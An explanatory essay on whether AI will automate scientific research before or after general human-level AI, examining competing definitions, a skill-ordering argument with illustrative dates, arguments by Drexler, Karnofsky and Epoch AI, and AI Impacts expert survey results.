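# Will science be automated before or after general human-level AI?

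## The two milestones and what "before" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does part of scientific research. Many people in the field expect it to do all of it eventually, and many also expect AI that can do everything else people do. They disagree about which will come first. Some think machines will take over research early, since research needs little physical labour and few social roles. Others think research will be among the last things machines master, because a researcher has to choose good problems, judge experiments and go on learning for years. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount of it comes from the definitions, and on some definitions logic alone settles most of the answer.

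Automated science is AI doing all the work of research, from choosing the question to judging the result, without needing human researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, describes nearly the same thing: systems that do novel research at or above the level of human experts, from forming the hypothesis to running the experiment. The review names Holden Karnofsky as one of the first to treat this as a threshold, calling it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). It also lists automated science among the definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under that definition the two milestones are the same event, so the question of which comes first does not arise.

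### Versions of human-level AI

Most people mean something broader by human-level AI, and the most demanding definition covers every task. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and defined the milestone as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The definition still includes wiring a new house and writing a good research paper.

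Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers to the two questions should have been close together, but they were decades apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suspect the wording affected the answers, or that people pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

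A narrower version covers every cognitive task but excludes physical work such as wiring. Tom Davidson's definition, which the blog post *A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022) reproduces, requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Sarma and colleagues also list a stricter version, "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which must match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive work, including learning new skills.

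Davidson's test and the survey's test for general human-level AI both include a price condition, while the definition of automated science does not. A system that did excellent research at a hundred times a scientist's salary would therefore count as automated science but fail both tests. This difference alone tilts the comparison slightly towards science coming first.

Another definition sets the bar at the typical person. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats like developing new scientific theories. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote,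 also places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Gary Marcus argues in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that Legg's bar is lower than the one the two of them had publicly discussed a year earlier. The bar matters for the question of order because typical people do not develop scientific theories, so a machine could meet it without being able to develop them either.

### Uneven capability profiles

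AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, a pattern researchers often call "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants in which AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a way to measure this unevenness. They split cognition into ten faculties, such as reasoning, memory, learning and social cognition. They would then give the same tests to an AI system and to a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and record what share of the people the system beats on each faculty. A system could outdo 99% of people at reasoning and fewer than half at learning, a gap that an average score would hide. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues,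 in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), warn that developers often use a system's strengths to make up for its weaknesses, for instance by having it look up documents instead of remembering them, which makes it seem more general than it is. The widest gap may be between intellectual and physical tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists graduate-level science questions among the tests where AI has surpassed human experts, and household chores by robots among those where people still do better.

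AI's abilities are uneven, so machines reach human level at different skills on different dates. The order of the two milestones depends on which skills come last. If machines reached human level at every skill on the same day, the two milestones would coincide.

### The ordering argument

Suppose science needs a set of skills S, and human-level AI needs a set G. Write t_i for the date when machines first have skill i at the level the work demands. A milestone that needs all of its skills arrives when the last of them does:

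T(science) = the latest t_i among the skills in S

T(human-level AI) = the latest t_i among the skills in G

Research is one of the things people do, so if G covers every task, it includes every skill in S. Science therefore can't be automated after human-level AI arrives, because an AI with every skill in G already has every skill in S. Science is automated before human-level AI only if some skill outside S arrives later than every skill in S.

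Here is an example with five skills and invented dates. One is research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments when there is no quick way to check whether a choice is good.

| Skill | Does science need it? | Dates if taste comes early | Dates if taste comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | Yes | 2026 | 2026 |
| Running experiments on a computer | Yes | 2027 | 2027 |
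| Research taste | Yes | 2030 | 2038 |
| Negotiating in person | No | 2031 | 2031 |
| Household repairs | No | 2035 | 2035 |
| **Automated science** | | **2030** | **2038** |
| **AI that can do every task** | | **2035** | **2038** |

If AI acquires taste in 2030, automated science comes five years before AI that can do every task. If taste arrives in 2038 instead, the gap disappears, even though the other four dates are the same. In that column, AI has two of the three scientific skills by 2027, but science still isn't fully automated until 2038. So a long list of research tasks that AI can already do is weaker evidence about the order than it looks, because the order depends on when AI can do the remaining ones.

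The gap can also grow for reasons unrelated to science. If household repairs weren't automated until 2050, the gap in the taste-early column would be twenty years. Someone can therefore believe in "science first" just because they expect slow progress in robotics.

Treating research as a list of skills is crude. Burnell and colleagues point out that faculties interact, and that a full test has to show how well a system combines them. The argument still holds, because combining skills can go on both lists as a skill of its own. But the more research draws on everything else a person can do, the closer the two lists are to identical. The gap is zero if research is what computer scientists call AI-complete, meaning that only a system able to solve all the problems people can solve could do it.

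The dates may also depend on one another. AI that automates AI research might bring forward the dates for negotiation and repairs, perhaps by a lot, which would shorten the gap without reversing the order.

### How science could still come after

The argument requires S to be contained in G, and the typical-person definition breaks that condition. A cognitive test that leaves out whatever most people can't do excludes research taste, and it excludes household repairs because they are physical. Negotiation is then the last skill a machine needs, and it passes the test in 2031 in both columns. Automated science comes one year before typical-level AGI if taste comes early, and seven years after it if taste comes last. On Legg's scale, the ordering argument holds for full AGI, which includes developing new scientific theories, but fails for minimal AGI.

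However, a typical-level bar does not force science to be automated second. A system clears the bar only when its weakest counted skill reaches that level, and by then its stronger skills may be far higher. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, since current models are already superhuman in many respects. Whether research taste will be one of those tasks is an open question.

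Science could also come second because people measure the two milestones differently. "Human-level AI" nearly always refers to what machines *can* do. Grace and colleagues included "Think feasibility, not adoption" in their definition, and they counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. But "automated" is easily read as a claim about what machines *actually* do, which in science means which experiments run with no scientist in charge.

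Years can pass between the two. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is part of widely used products or workflows; and when its effects on society become measurable. They note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will be so slow, given that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But suppose universities, funders and journals took six years to hand research over. Judged by use rather than capability, science in the taste-early column would then be automated in 2036, a year after machines became *able* to do every task.

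The original result holds again if both milestones are judged by the same standard. If human-level AI also required machines to actually be doing all the work, that work would include research, so research would be automated by then at the latest.

### Three kinds of science

"Science" is too coarse a word for this question, since different fields need different skills.

AI research is the case that forecasters watch most closely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and distinguishes it from fields like materials science and drug discovery. Most of it happens on computers, where an AI system can run the experiments itself. However, the definition also includes designing and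 manufacturing better hardware, and chip factories involve a good deal of physical work.

Mathematics needs no experimental equipment. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, Noah Smith describes it as a language with very formal rules and expects AI to become superhuman at it, though he cautions that every field has different requirements. A proof can also be checked step by step, but choosing which theorems are worth proving still takes taste, and a hunch about what to try next can seldom be checked in the same way.

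Laboratory science complicates the ordering argument because, unlike mathematics and AI research on a computer, it requires samples, instruments and hands. If human-level AI means AI that can do every *cognitive* task, then bench work belongs to S but not to G. Suppose machines master bench work in 2034. In the taste-early column, they can do every cognitive task by 2031, so laboratory science is automated three years after human-level AI in the cognitive sense, but a year before AI that can do every task. One can avoid this by letting human technicians do the bench work and asking only whether AI does the thinking. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker milestone than automated science.

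Each field therefore has its own automation date, and science as a whole is automated only when its slowest field is. If AI had automated mathematics but not the laboratory sciences, it would be too early to say that it had automated science.

### All of the work, or most of it

Toner and colleagues use "full automation" to mean that AI systems drive the entire process of AI research, and "automation" more loosely for any use of AI that speeds the research up. They roughly divide the work into engineers' tasks, such as writing code, fixing bugs and monitoring experiments, and scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and deciding which ideas deserve computing power. At the time of their workshop, in July 2025, AI seemed most useful for the engineering tasks. A laboratory could automate nearly all of its engineering and still be far from full automation,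 because it would depend on a few people for scientific judgement.

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement). A 4 means that AI completes most of the task while a human supervises, corrects and approves. A field whose tasks were all rated 4 would look largely automated from outside but would still need its researchers.

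The share of tasks that AI has automated depends on how finely the job is divided, and Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows which tasks must be automated before runaway progress begins. Some tasks may disappear instead of being automated. For example, human researchers write memos to share their findings, but AI systems might not need them.

The word "most" also makes the definition of AGI ambiguous. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", and a machine can do most work while lacking the one skill still needed to automate science. In the taste-last column, four of the five skills are in place by 2035. If four out of five counts as general, AGI arrives that year, and automated science follows three years later.

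## Karnofsky's case for science first, and the case against

Science can be automated before general human-level AI only if research doesn't require everything people can do. Karnofsky's essay *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), which introduced PASTA, is the best-known defence of the idea that it doesn't. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had made a similar case for AI research alone. Drexler mainly wanted to show that nobody needs to build a dangerous general agent, and Karnofsky that this century could be the most important in history, rather than to settle which milestone comes first. Both texts contain most of a case for "science first", but the reader has to put it together.

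### Research as a collection of services

Drexler starts by supposing that advances in AI will let people automate every human task, bit by bit. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so he concludes that advances in AI will let people automate those parts too. In slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he described research and development (R&D) as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

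The logic is fine, but it applies equally to nursing or plumbing, so it can't show that AI research will be automated early. To show that, Drexler also needs to claim that the tasks in AI research are only loosely connected and that none of them "requires universal competence". His examples include developing training algorithms, building benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), searching for better network designs and designing chips. A program that designs chips doesn't need to be able to handle customer complaints. If a specialised program can do each task, and other programs can coordinate them, a company could automate AI research without a single system that is good at everything.

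In Drexler's model, automated AI research might produce a general agent but does not need one. The collection of programs is general as a whole, because it can build a new service whenever somebody wants one. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Earlier writers had often imagined a general agent that rewrites itself into something smarter.

He does predict that high-level services will come before general agents, but this is partly a prediction about how engineers will structure the AI, since a large enough collection of services could do every human task without any general agent. The part of the model that bears on whether science or human-level AI comes first is the idea that automated AI research will come before the full range of services, because it makes the others quick to build.

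In 2019 he could point to programs that searched for better training settings, learning rules and network designs, though people still had to tell each program what range of options to search. He expected new search ranges and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, while human work shifted towards describing tasks and evaluating results. But automating science includes automating the choice of questions and the judgment of results. In the future he describes in most detail, machines do nearly everything except these two tasks, which require taste.

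Drexler also argues that AI doesn't have to learn the way researchers do. A brilliant scientist who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers already separate ability from learning, since they can release a fixed version of a system and use the experience of many copies to build the next one. This separation works better for a problem that takes an afternoon than for a project that takes a year, because over a year the scientist would forget which experiments had failed and repeat them.

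Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), agrees that separate services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system, but he doubts that complex work splits up so neatly. To write his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he can't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He adds that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to build them once, in one system.

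Ngo's last objection matters most for whether automated science or general AI comes first. Something has to combine the services when a new kind of task comes up, and Ngo thinks this coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world. New kinds of task come up all the time in research. If only a generally capable coordinator can handle them, a company can't automate research with narrow tools alone.

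Four years later, Drexler conceded part of this in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He had envisaged specialised systems, but large language models (AI trained on huge amounts of text) were a single general technology that could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still saw specialisation, because developers adapt the general models to particular jobs. But he accepted that the models had significantly weakened his argument that general systems are more complicated to build. They also weaken the argument that research will be automated first because narrow research tools are easier to build than general AI. Other reasons for expecting research first remain, since a general model can still be much better at research than at other things.

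### What PASTA requires

Karnofsky defines PASTA as AI, whether one system or many, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. That work includes far more than AI research, but PASTA doesn't have to be able to look after a toddler, win an election or cook dinner. He introduced the term partly to avoid the "unnecessary baggage" of debates about AGI.

Karnofsky writes that something narrower than AGI, "as PASTA might be", would be enough to make this the most important century. This claim is about consequences, and he never says outright that PASTA will arrive before AGI. The order depends on whether PASTA is narrower than AGI, and by how much.

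To explain how people might build it, Karnofsky begins with a deliberately unrealistic picture. An AI plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves include downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges scores how much each move helps. He then gives three more practical routes:

- Developers train separate AIs for separate roles, such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, and later train "manager" AIs to hand out the work.
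- They train AIs as judges, perhaps one for originality and one for errors, and use the judges to train a third AI that writes papers.
- They train AIs in general human abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming, and the AIs then learn science much as a student would.

Karnofsky doesn't discuss it, but these routes have different implications for whether science or general AI comes first. A team of specialists with managers could be excellent at science and bad at almost everything else. But an AI that can learn from any textbook could also learn accounting or contract law, so by the time it could do science, it would probably be close to doing most other desk work. PASTA built by the third route would therefore lack much of the narrowness that made it different from AGI.

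The second route runs into the problem of taste. Karnofsky suggests training one judge on how often later papers cite a piece of work, then using its verdicts to train another judge that sees only the paper and the earlier literature. This could work, but citations take years to accumulate and partly reflect fashion. A judge trained on them might learn which papers scientists like to cite, which isn't quite the same as learning which research is worth doing.

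### The last one per cent

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky later called full automation the weakest part of his case. AI might manage 99% of what science needs and still fail to transform it, because the missing 1% could hold back everything else. For example, AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory clearance.

How much it holds things back depends on time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI reduces some of the work to almost nothing while the rest takes as long as before. Then

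largest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the original time that AI can't shorten)

A 100-day project can go 100 times faster if only one day of it can't be automated, but only five times faster if 20 days can't, however good the AI is. A clinical trial may be a single task and still take up most of the years, so we can infer very little about speed from the fact that "99% of tasks" are automated. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) expects it wherever fast digital work meets the slow physical world, such as in drug trials.

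The bottlenecks that Karnofsky lists, however, affect the question of order differently. If AI can't run an experiment, it lacks a skill that laboratory science needs, and that delays automation. If a regulator won't approve the experiment, the AI may have the skill but lack permission. And if cells take three weeks to grow, a fully automated laboratory has to wait just as a human one does. Such waits could prevent the explosive progress he predicts without changing which milestone comes first.

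Karnofsky accepts the objection as "about right" and admits that he hasn't spelled out how AI could automate every step. He answers that only a fairly small set of activities needs this extreme automation. It might be enough for AI to develop better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, which would feed back into more energy, materials and computing power.

The list is short but includes a great deal of physical work. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, proposed a similar milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence: a population of AI systems that could keep itself going if every human died. The systems would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, but says it would require a very broad range of extreme capabilities. Robots that could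 do all this could probably also do household repairs, such as fixing a kitchen sink.

Karnofsky's defence therefore contains a tension. The case for science first depends on there being skills that research doesn't need, and manual skills are the most obvious examples. If the feedback loop needs robots that can mine and manufacture, AI has far fewer skills left to gain afterwards. Research could still be automated early, but the explosive growth he expects from it might not begin until those robots exist.

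### The steps of research

Before she proposed that milestone, Cotra wrote *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, in which she imagined PASTA as a single "scientist model" called Alex. A company uses human feedback to train Alex on everything from software development to novel-writing, then puts many copies to work on research. Cotra contrasted Alex with Drexler's specialised services, and said she mainly expected more division of labour between models. Her scenario is still useful because automated science arrives inside a system that is already quite general.

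One reader replied in 2022 that any PASTA system would need roughly human-level general intelligence, and divided research into ten steps to show why. The table lists those steps with a rough judgement of what each one requires.

| Step | Bodily skill? | Understanding of people? | Open-ended judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the papers | No | A little | A little |
| Find gaps and open problems | No | A little | Yes |
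| Choose a problem | No | Some, to know what others will find useful | Yes |
| Think of hypotheses | No | Only if the subject is people | Yes |
| Think of experiments | No, though it helps to know what hands and instruments can do | Only if the subject is people | Yes |
| Judge the ideas and pick experiments | No | Only if the subject is people | Yes |
| Carry out the experiments | Yes in a laboratory, no on a computer | Some, if there are patients or volunteers | Some, when things go wrong |
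| Decide which hypothesis the results support | No | Only if the subject is people | Yes |
| Write the paper | No | Some, to know what readers will follow | A little |
| Judge the finished paper | No | A little | Yes |

Only one step of research requires physical work, and only in some fields. Understanding people helps at several steps, but outside psychology, medicine and the social sciences it rarely decides whether the research succeeds. Much other human work, such as childcare, roofing and selling houses, depends on physical work, understanding people, or both. This supports Karnofsky's case, because AI could automate science before it acquires many of the skills those jobs require.

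Seven of the ten steps need open-ended judgement, though, and the reader replied that five of these might require general intelligence: thinking of hypotheses, thinking of experiments, choosing between experiments, interpreting the results and judging the paper. Machine learning needs feedback, but people find it hard to give good feedback on these steps, clear successes are rare, and it can take a very long time to find out whether a choice was right. Choosing the problem seems to belong on the list for the same reasons, although the reader left it off.

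The reader granted that a system able to do all ten steps would still be narrower than a fully general one, especially if it used a separate model for each step. But the reader argued that anyone who had built such a system would already have overcome almost all the obstacles to AGI, so any gap between the two milestones might be too short to matter.

Others in the discussion raised two objections. The first was that a sceptic could have made a similar argument about language models in 2017 and been wrong about many of the tasks. The reader fairly answered that this objection would work against *any* claim that AI needs a breakthrough. The second, which seems better, was that in some fields, such as mathematics, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Interpreting the results is one of the hardest steps in drug research, but mathematics hardly requires it once there is a valid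 proof. The reply is therefore much stronger for some sciences than for others.

The list also leaves out much of what scientists do, such as raising money, training students and persuading colleagues. Adding these would make research look more social. But much of this work exists because the researchers are human, and a laboratory staffed by AI might not need to train students.

### Is science AI-complete?

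The gap may be short or nonexistent, depending on whether research judgement is a separate skill or just general intelligence applied to research. People who suspect the latter sometimes call science "AI-complete". Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, quotes a 1991 dictionary of programmers' slang that gives human-level vision and language understanding as examples of AI-complete problems.

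Programmers modelled the word on "NP-complete", a term from the mathematics of computation. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to a certain large class and a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one such problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Yampolskiy defines AI-completeness in the same way. He imagines a "human oracle", a function that can give any answer that any human mind could give. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

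1. The human oracle can solve it.
2. A program can quickly translate every other problem that the oracle can solve into this one.

He then argues that the Turing test is AI-complete. In this test, a machine has to give written answers that a judge can't tell from a person's. People can pass it, so it meets the first condition. It meets the second because the judge can ask about any problem that people can solve in writing, and a machine that could always pass would have to solve it. Chess fails the second condition because a chessboard can't hold enough information to express most other problems.

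Nobody has proved anything like this for science, and a proof would be difficult under this definition. Yampolskiy's problems have a written input and a written answer that humans could supply. In research, finding the question is part of the job, there may be no known answer, and some of the work happens in a laboratory. Science also fails the first condition because it includes questions that no human has managed to answer, so it could at most be "AI-hard", which means at least as difficult as an AI-complete problem. Yampolskiy puts computer programming in that category because some programming tasks are beyond people too.

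"What would a typical person reply to this sentence?" is arguably a question for psychology. An AI that could answer every such question could pass the Turing test, so science in the widest sense would be AI-hard. But this argument relies on some science being about people, so it doesn't show that research on catalysts or prime numbers is AI-hard.

One possible problem in AI research is to build a machine that can do everything people do, so an AI that could solve every problem in the field could build one. However, that general machine would be a product of automated research and would come after it, as in Drexler's model. The argument also assumes an AI with far more than human ability. Human researchers worked on AI for decades without building such a machine, so an AI that merely matched them wouldn't automatically be general.

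For a forecast, then, an argument about how abilities develop would be more useful than a formal proof. To show that science can't come first, one would have to argue that any AI able to do research in even a narrow field like pure mathematics, from choosing the question to judging the result, must already have every other human skill or be able to learn it almost at once. For human-level AI in the widest sense, which includes physical skills, this claim looks false, because proving theorems doesn't seem to require being able to repair a roof. The claim is more plausible for purely cognitive skills. Great scientists can be hopeless negotiators, which suggests that the skills are separate, but those scientists still have an ordinary person's general intelligence to build on.

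The record of such claims is mixed. Yampolskiy lists machine translation among the problems that are probably AI-complete, but Drexler used it as his example of a limited service that might become superhuman without turning into a general agent. Language models learned to translate along with many other skills, but they didn't learn to do household repairs. Research judgement might similarly arrive at roughly the same time as many other mental skills, while manual skills lag behind.

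### Epoch AI on what research is worth

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raise a different challenge, from economics, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argue against the view that AI will change the world mainly by speeding up research, which they find in the writing and interviews of the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They make one claim about economic value and another about the order of automation, and either could be true without the other.

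The claim about value starts from American growth figures. Labour productivity, meaning output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of this came from capital, such as more and better machines. About 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Private R&D accounted for about 0.2 points of that, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D added about as much again. So

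(0.2 + 0.2) / 1.9 ≈ 21%

Formal research therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. The rest of the growth in total factor productivity came from things such as better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, amounts roughly proportional to their shares of growth.

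They also compare elasticities, which measure how much output rises when one input rises. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6, so 10% more labour gives about 6% more output. They put the figure for R&D at roughly a fifth of that, so 10% more R&D would give a little over 1% more output. Even if R&D were responsible for *all* growth in total factor productivity, which they doubt, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour. They conclude that automating ordinary labour would be worth more than automating research.

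This is reasonable as a claim about measured output, but elasticities describe fairly small changes to an economy in which people do the research. Nobody knows how well they hold if the amount of research rises a thousandfold. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that fully automated R&D and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. That would be a very large gain in an economy whose productivity grows by 1.9% a year, so research can be very valuable even if all other labour combined is worth more.

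Economic output also doesn't measure everything people value. One commenter on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to the essay, pointed out that a cure for cancer would be worth much more to humanity than its effect on the economy. Barnett, answering readers of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong, made a narrower claim, that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating the rest of labour. He said that this doesn't make technological progress less important, since progress also needs infrastructure, tools and people to put inventions to use.

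None of this settles which comes first, because a job worth trillions can be much harder to automate than one worth little. Value affects the order only because companies work harder to automate what is more profitable. Erdil and Barnett think this favours automating ordinary work first, since a company that does research captures only part of the benefit. Another reader on LessWrong concluded instead that money spent on automating one narrow task would be better spent on building artificial researchers that could automate 100,000 such tasks. That argument has some force for an AI company, which can use the results itself.

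### Which jobs come before research

The claim about order rests on what researchers do. Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a survey of American occupations, and guessed which need only abstract reasoning, in which they include writing and coding. They counted six, including only one of the five most important. Tasks that needed more included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need physical presence. Much of this work also required more than abstract reasoning.

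They infer from this that full automation of R&D needs a very broad set of abilities, including physical manipulation, teamwork and seeing a long project through. By the time AI has all of these, they argue, it will already have automated a large share of other jobs. They therefore reject the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else".

The labels are open to dispute. Planning and directing a study is labelled as more than abstract reasoning, while conferring with health departments is labelled as abstract reasoning alone, and one could argue for the reverse. Medical science is also one of the more hands-on kinds of research. Mathematicians don't handle toxic materials, and neither do AI researchers who run experiments on computers. For these two fields, the argument has to rest on long projects, teamwork and judgement, because little of the work is physical.

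The argument also assumes that an AI with the many abilities research needs could do other jobs by then. That follows only if those jobs need no additional abilities. This may well be true of routine office work, such as processing invoices or booking travel. It is less clear for retail work, one of the essay's examples of a more common job. A shop assistant has to deal with strangers and move goods around a crowded room, and a machine could be excellent at mathematics without being able to do either.

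Even if the inference is right, Erdil and Barnett conclude only that AI will automate a large share of the workforce before it fully takes over research, not that it will be able to do every human task by then. AI could automate most office work first, then research, and then nursing and plumbing. That sequence fits their prediction and still puts automated science before AI that can do every task. It contradicts only the stronger claim that science comes before everything else. Under the looser definition in OpenAI's charter, the same sequence might put AGI before automated science.

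AI research may be an exception even to the milder prediction. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* gives five reasons why it could be among the first remote jobs that AI takes over:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would be worthwhile even if the first capable AI workers were expensive to run.
- Research rewards extra ability more than most jobs do.
- It tolerates mistakes, because the best ideas matter far more than the number of bad ones. Surgery is the opposite.
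- Few regulations require a human to do it.
- AI companies know the work well and have years of their own records to train on.

The points about salaries and regulation are mainly about where companies would use AI first, so they matter less if the question is what machines can do. The point about mistakes is more relevant. A system that has nine bad ideas for every brilliant one might make a good researcher, even though it would make a terrible surgeon. However, somebody still has to pick out the brilliant idea, and a field isn't fully automated if people do this. In AI research, testing which idea is brilliant can take an expensive experiment.

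Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that AI research may not need much brilliance. He quotes Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and says researchers mostly take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. He thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but he is less sure how much of the research it can take over. He thinks there is at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved.

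That is the same 1% that worried Karnofsky. Clark answers that AI without original ideas could still improve itself, only more slowly. This is plausible for the next version of an existing system. But he also mentions two human ideas that changed the field, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and mixture-of-experts models. Human researchers occasionally come up with ideas like these, so an AI that couldn't would be doing most of their job but not all of it.

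Karnofsky's side can argue that science will be automated before AI can do every task by pointing to the manual trades, which need good robots, as long as laboratory work doesn't need equally good ones. Arguing that science will be automated before AI can do every *cognitive* task requires much more. AI would have to acquire research judgement before some other mental skill, and developers would have to find a way to train that judgement despite slow and unreliable feedback.

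To show that most jobs will be automated before research, Erdil and Barnett need research to depend on some ability that AI will acquire late and that most other jobs don't require. That ability could be judgement in mathematics and AI research, and manual skill in medicine. To show that automated science and AI that can do every task will arrive together, a sceptic would need science to be close to AI-complete, meaning that automating it takes an AI that can do nearly every human task, including physical work such as roofing.

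## Expert surveys from 2016 to 2026

AI researchers should have some sense of how hard their own work would be to automate, and several organisations have asked them what they expect. Respondents to the large surveys estimate dates for separate milestones. They aren't asked whether automated science or human-level AI will come first, so readers have to infer the order from the dates.

### The AI Impacts surveys

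The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, held in 2016. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. AI Impacts repeated it in 2022 with 738 respondents, and in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals.

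Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's points and then average the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

Some respondents dated the point when machines can do every *task*. Others dated the "full automation of labor", when machines can do every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues give the results of all three rounds:

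| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% dates from the 2023 survey can't both be right. Occupations consist of tasks, including coordinating tasks such as deciding what to do next. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The two groups of respondents should have held similar views, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

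Besides the possibility that "occupation" made people think of physical work, Grace and colleagues suggest a few explanations. Only people who got the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, though respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption for that to add 69 years. People who got the question about occupations also had to estimate first when four particular jobs could be automated, and name one that would be among the last. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Or they may have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, although the question was only about what is feasible.

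Sarma and colleagues misdescribe the earlier date, which makes the gap between the two dates look less strange than it is. They describe it as the date when machines can do most professions as well as a typical human, and most jobs could easily be automated decades before the last one. That wording comes from an older survey by other researchers, and AI Impacts deliberately chose a more demanding one.

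A smaller change of wording also moved the dates. In 2023, half the respondents gave a year for each probability and the other half gave a probability for each year, which are two ways of asking for the same curve. The first group gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group gave the same chance within 34 years.

### Where AI researchers put research

The survey about occupations asked about AI researchers, so it should be the best source on whether respondents expected AI research to be automated before or after general human-level AI. Grace and colleagues published the 2016 answers by the region where respondents took their first degree. The table shows the number of years from 2016 until respondents expected a 50% chance of automation, with the answers about every task for comparison.

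| Milestone | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 41 | 31 |
| Every task | 74 | 30 |
| AI researcher | 124 | 109 |
| Every occupation | 169 | 104 |

North Americans expected machines to do "every task" 50 years before they could do AI research, and for Asians the gap was 79 years. This is impossible, since AI research is one of those tasks. North Americans expected machines to do AI research 45 years before "every occupation", which fits the view that science comes first. Asians expected AI research five years after "every occupation", which is also impossible.

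A reader could therefore use this survey to support either side by choosing which wording of the human-level AI question to compare with. The wording shifts the answer by decades, so the survey can't reliably show any plausible gap between automated science and general AI.

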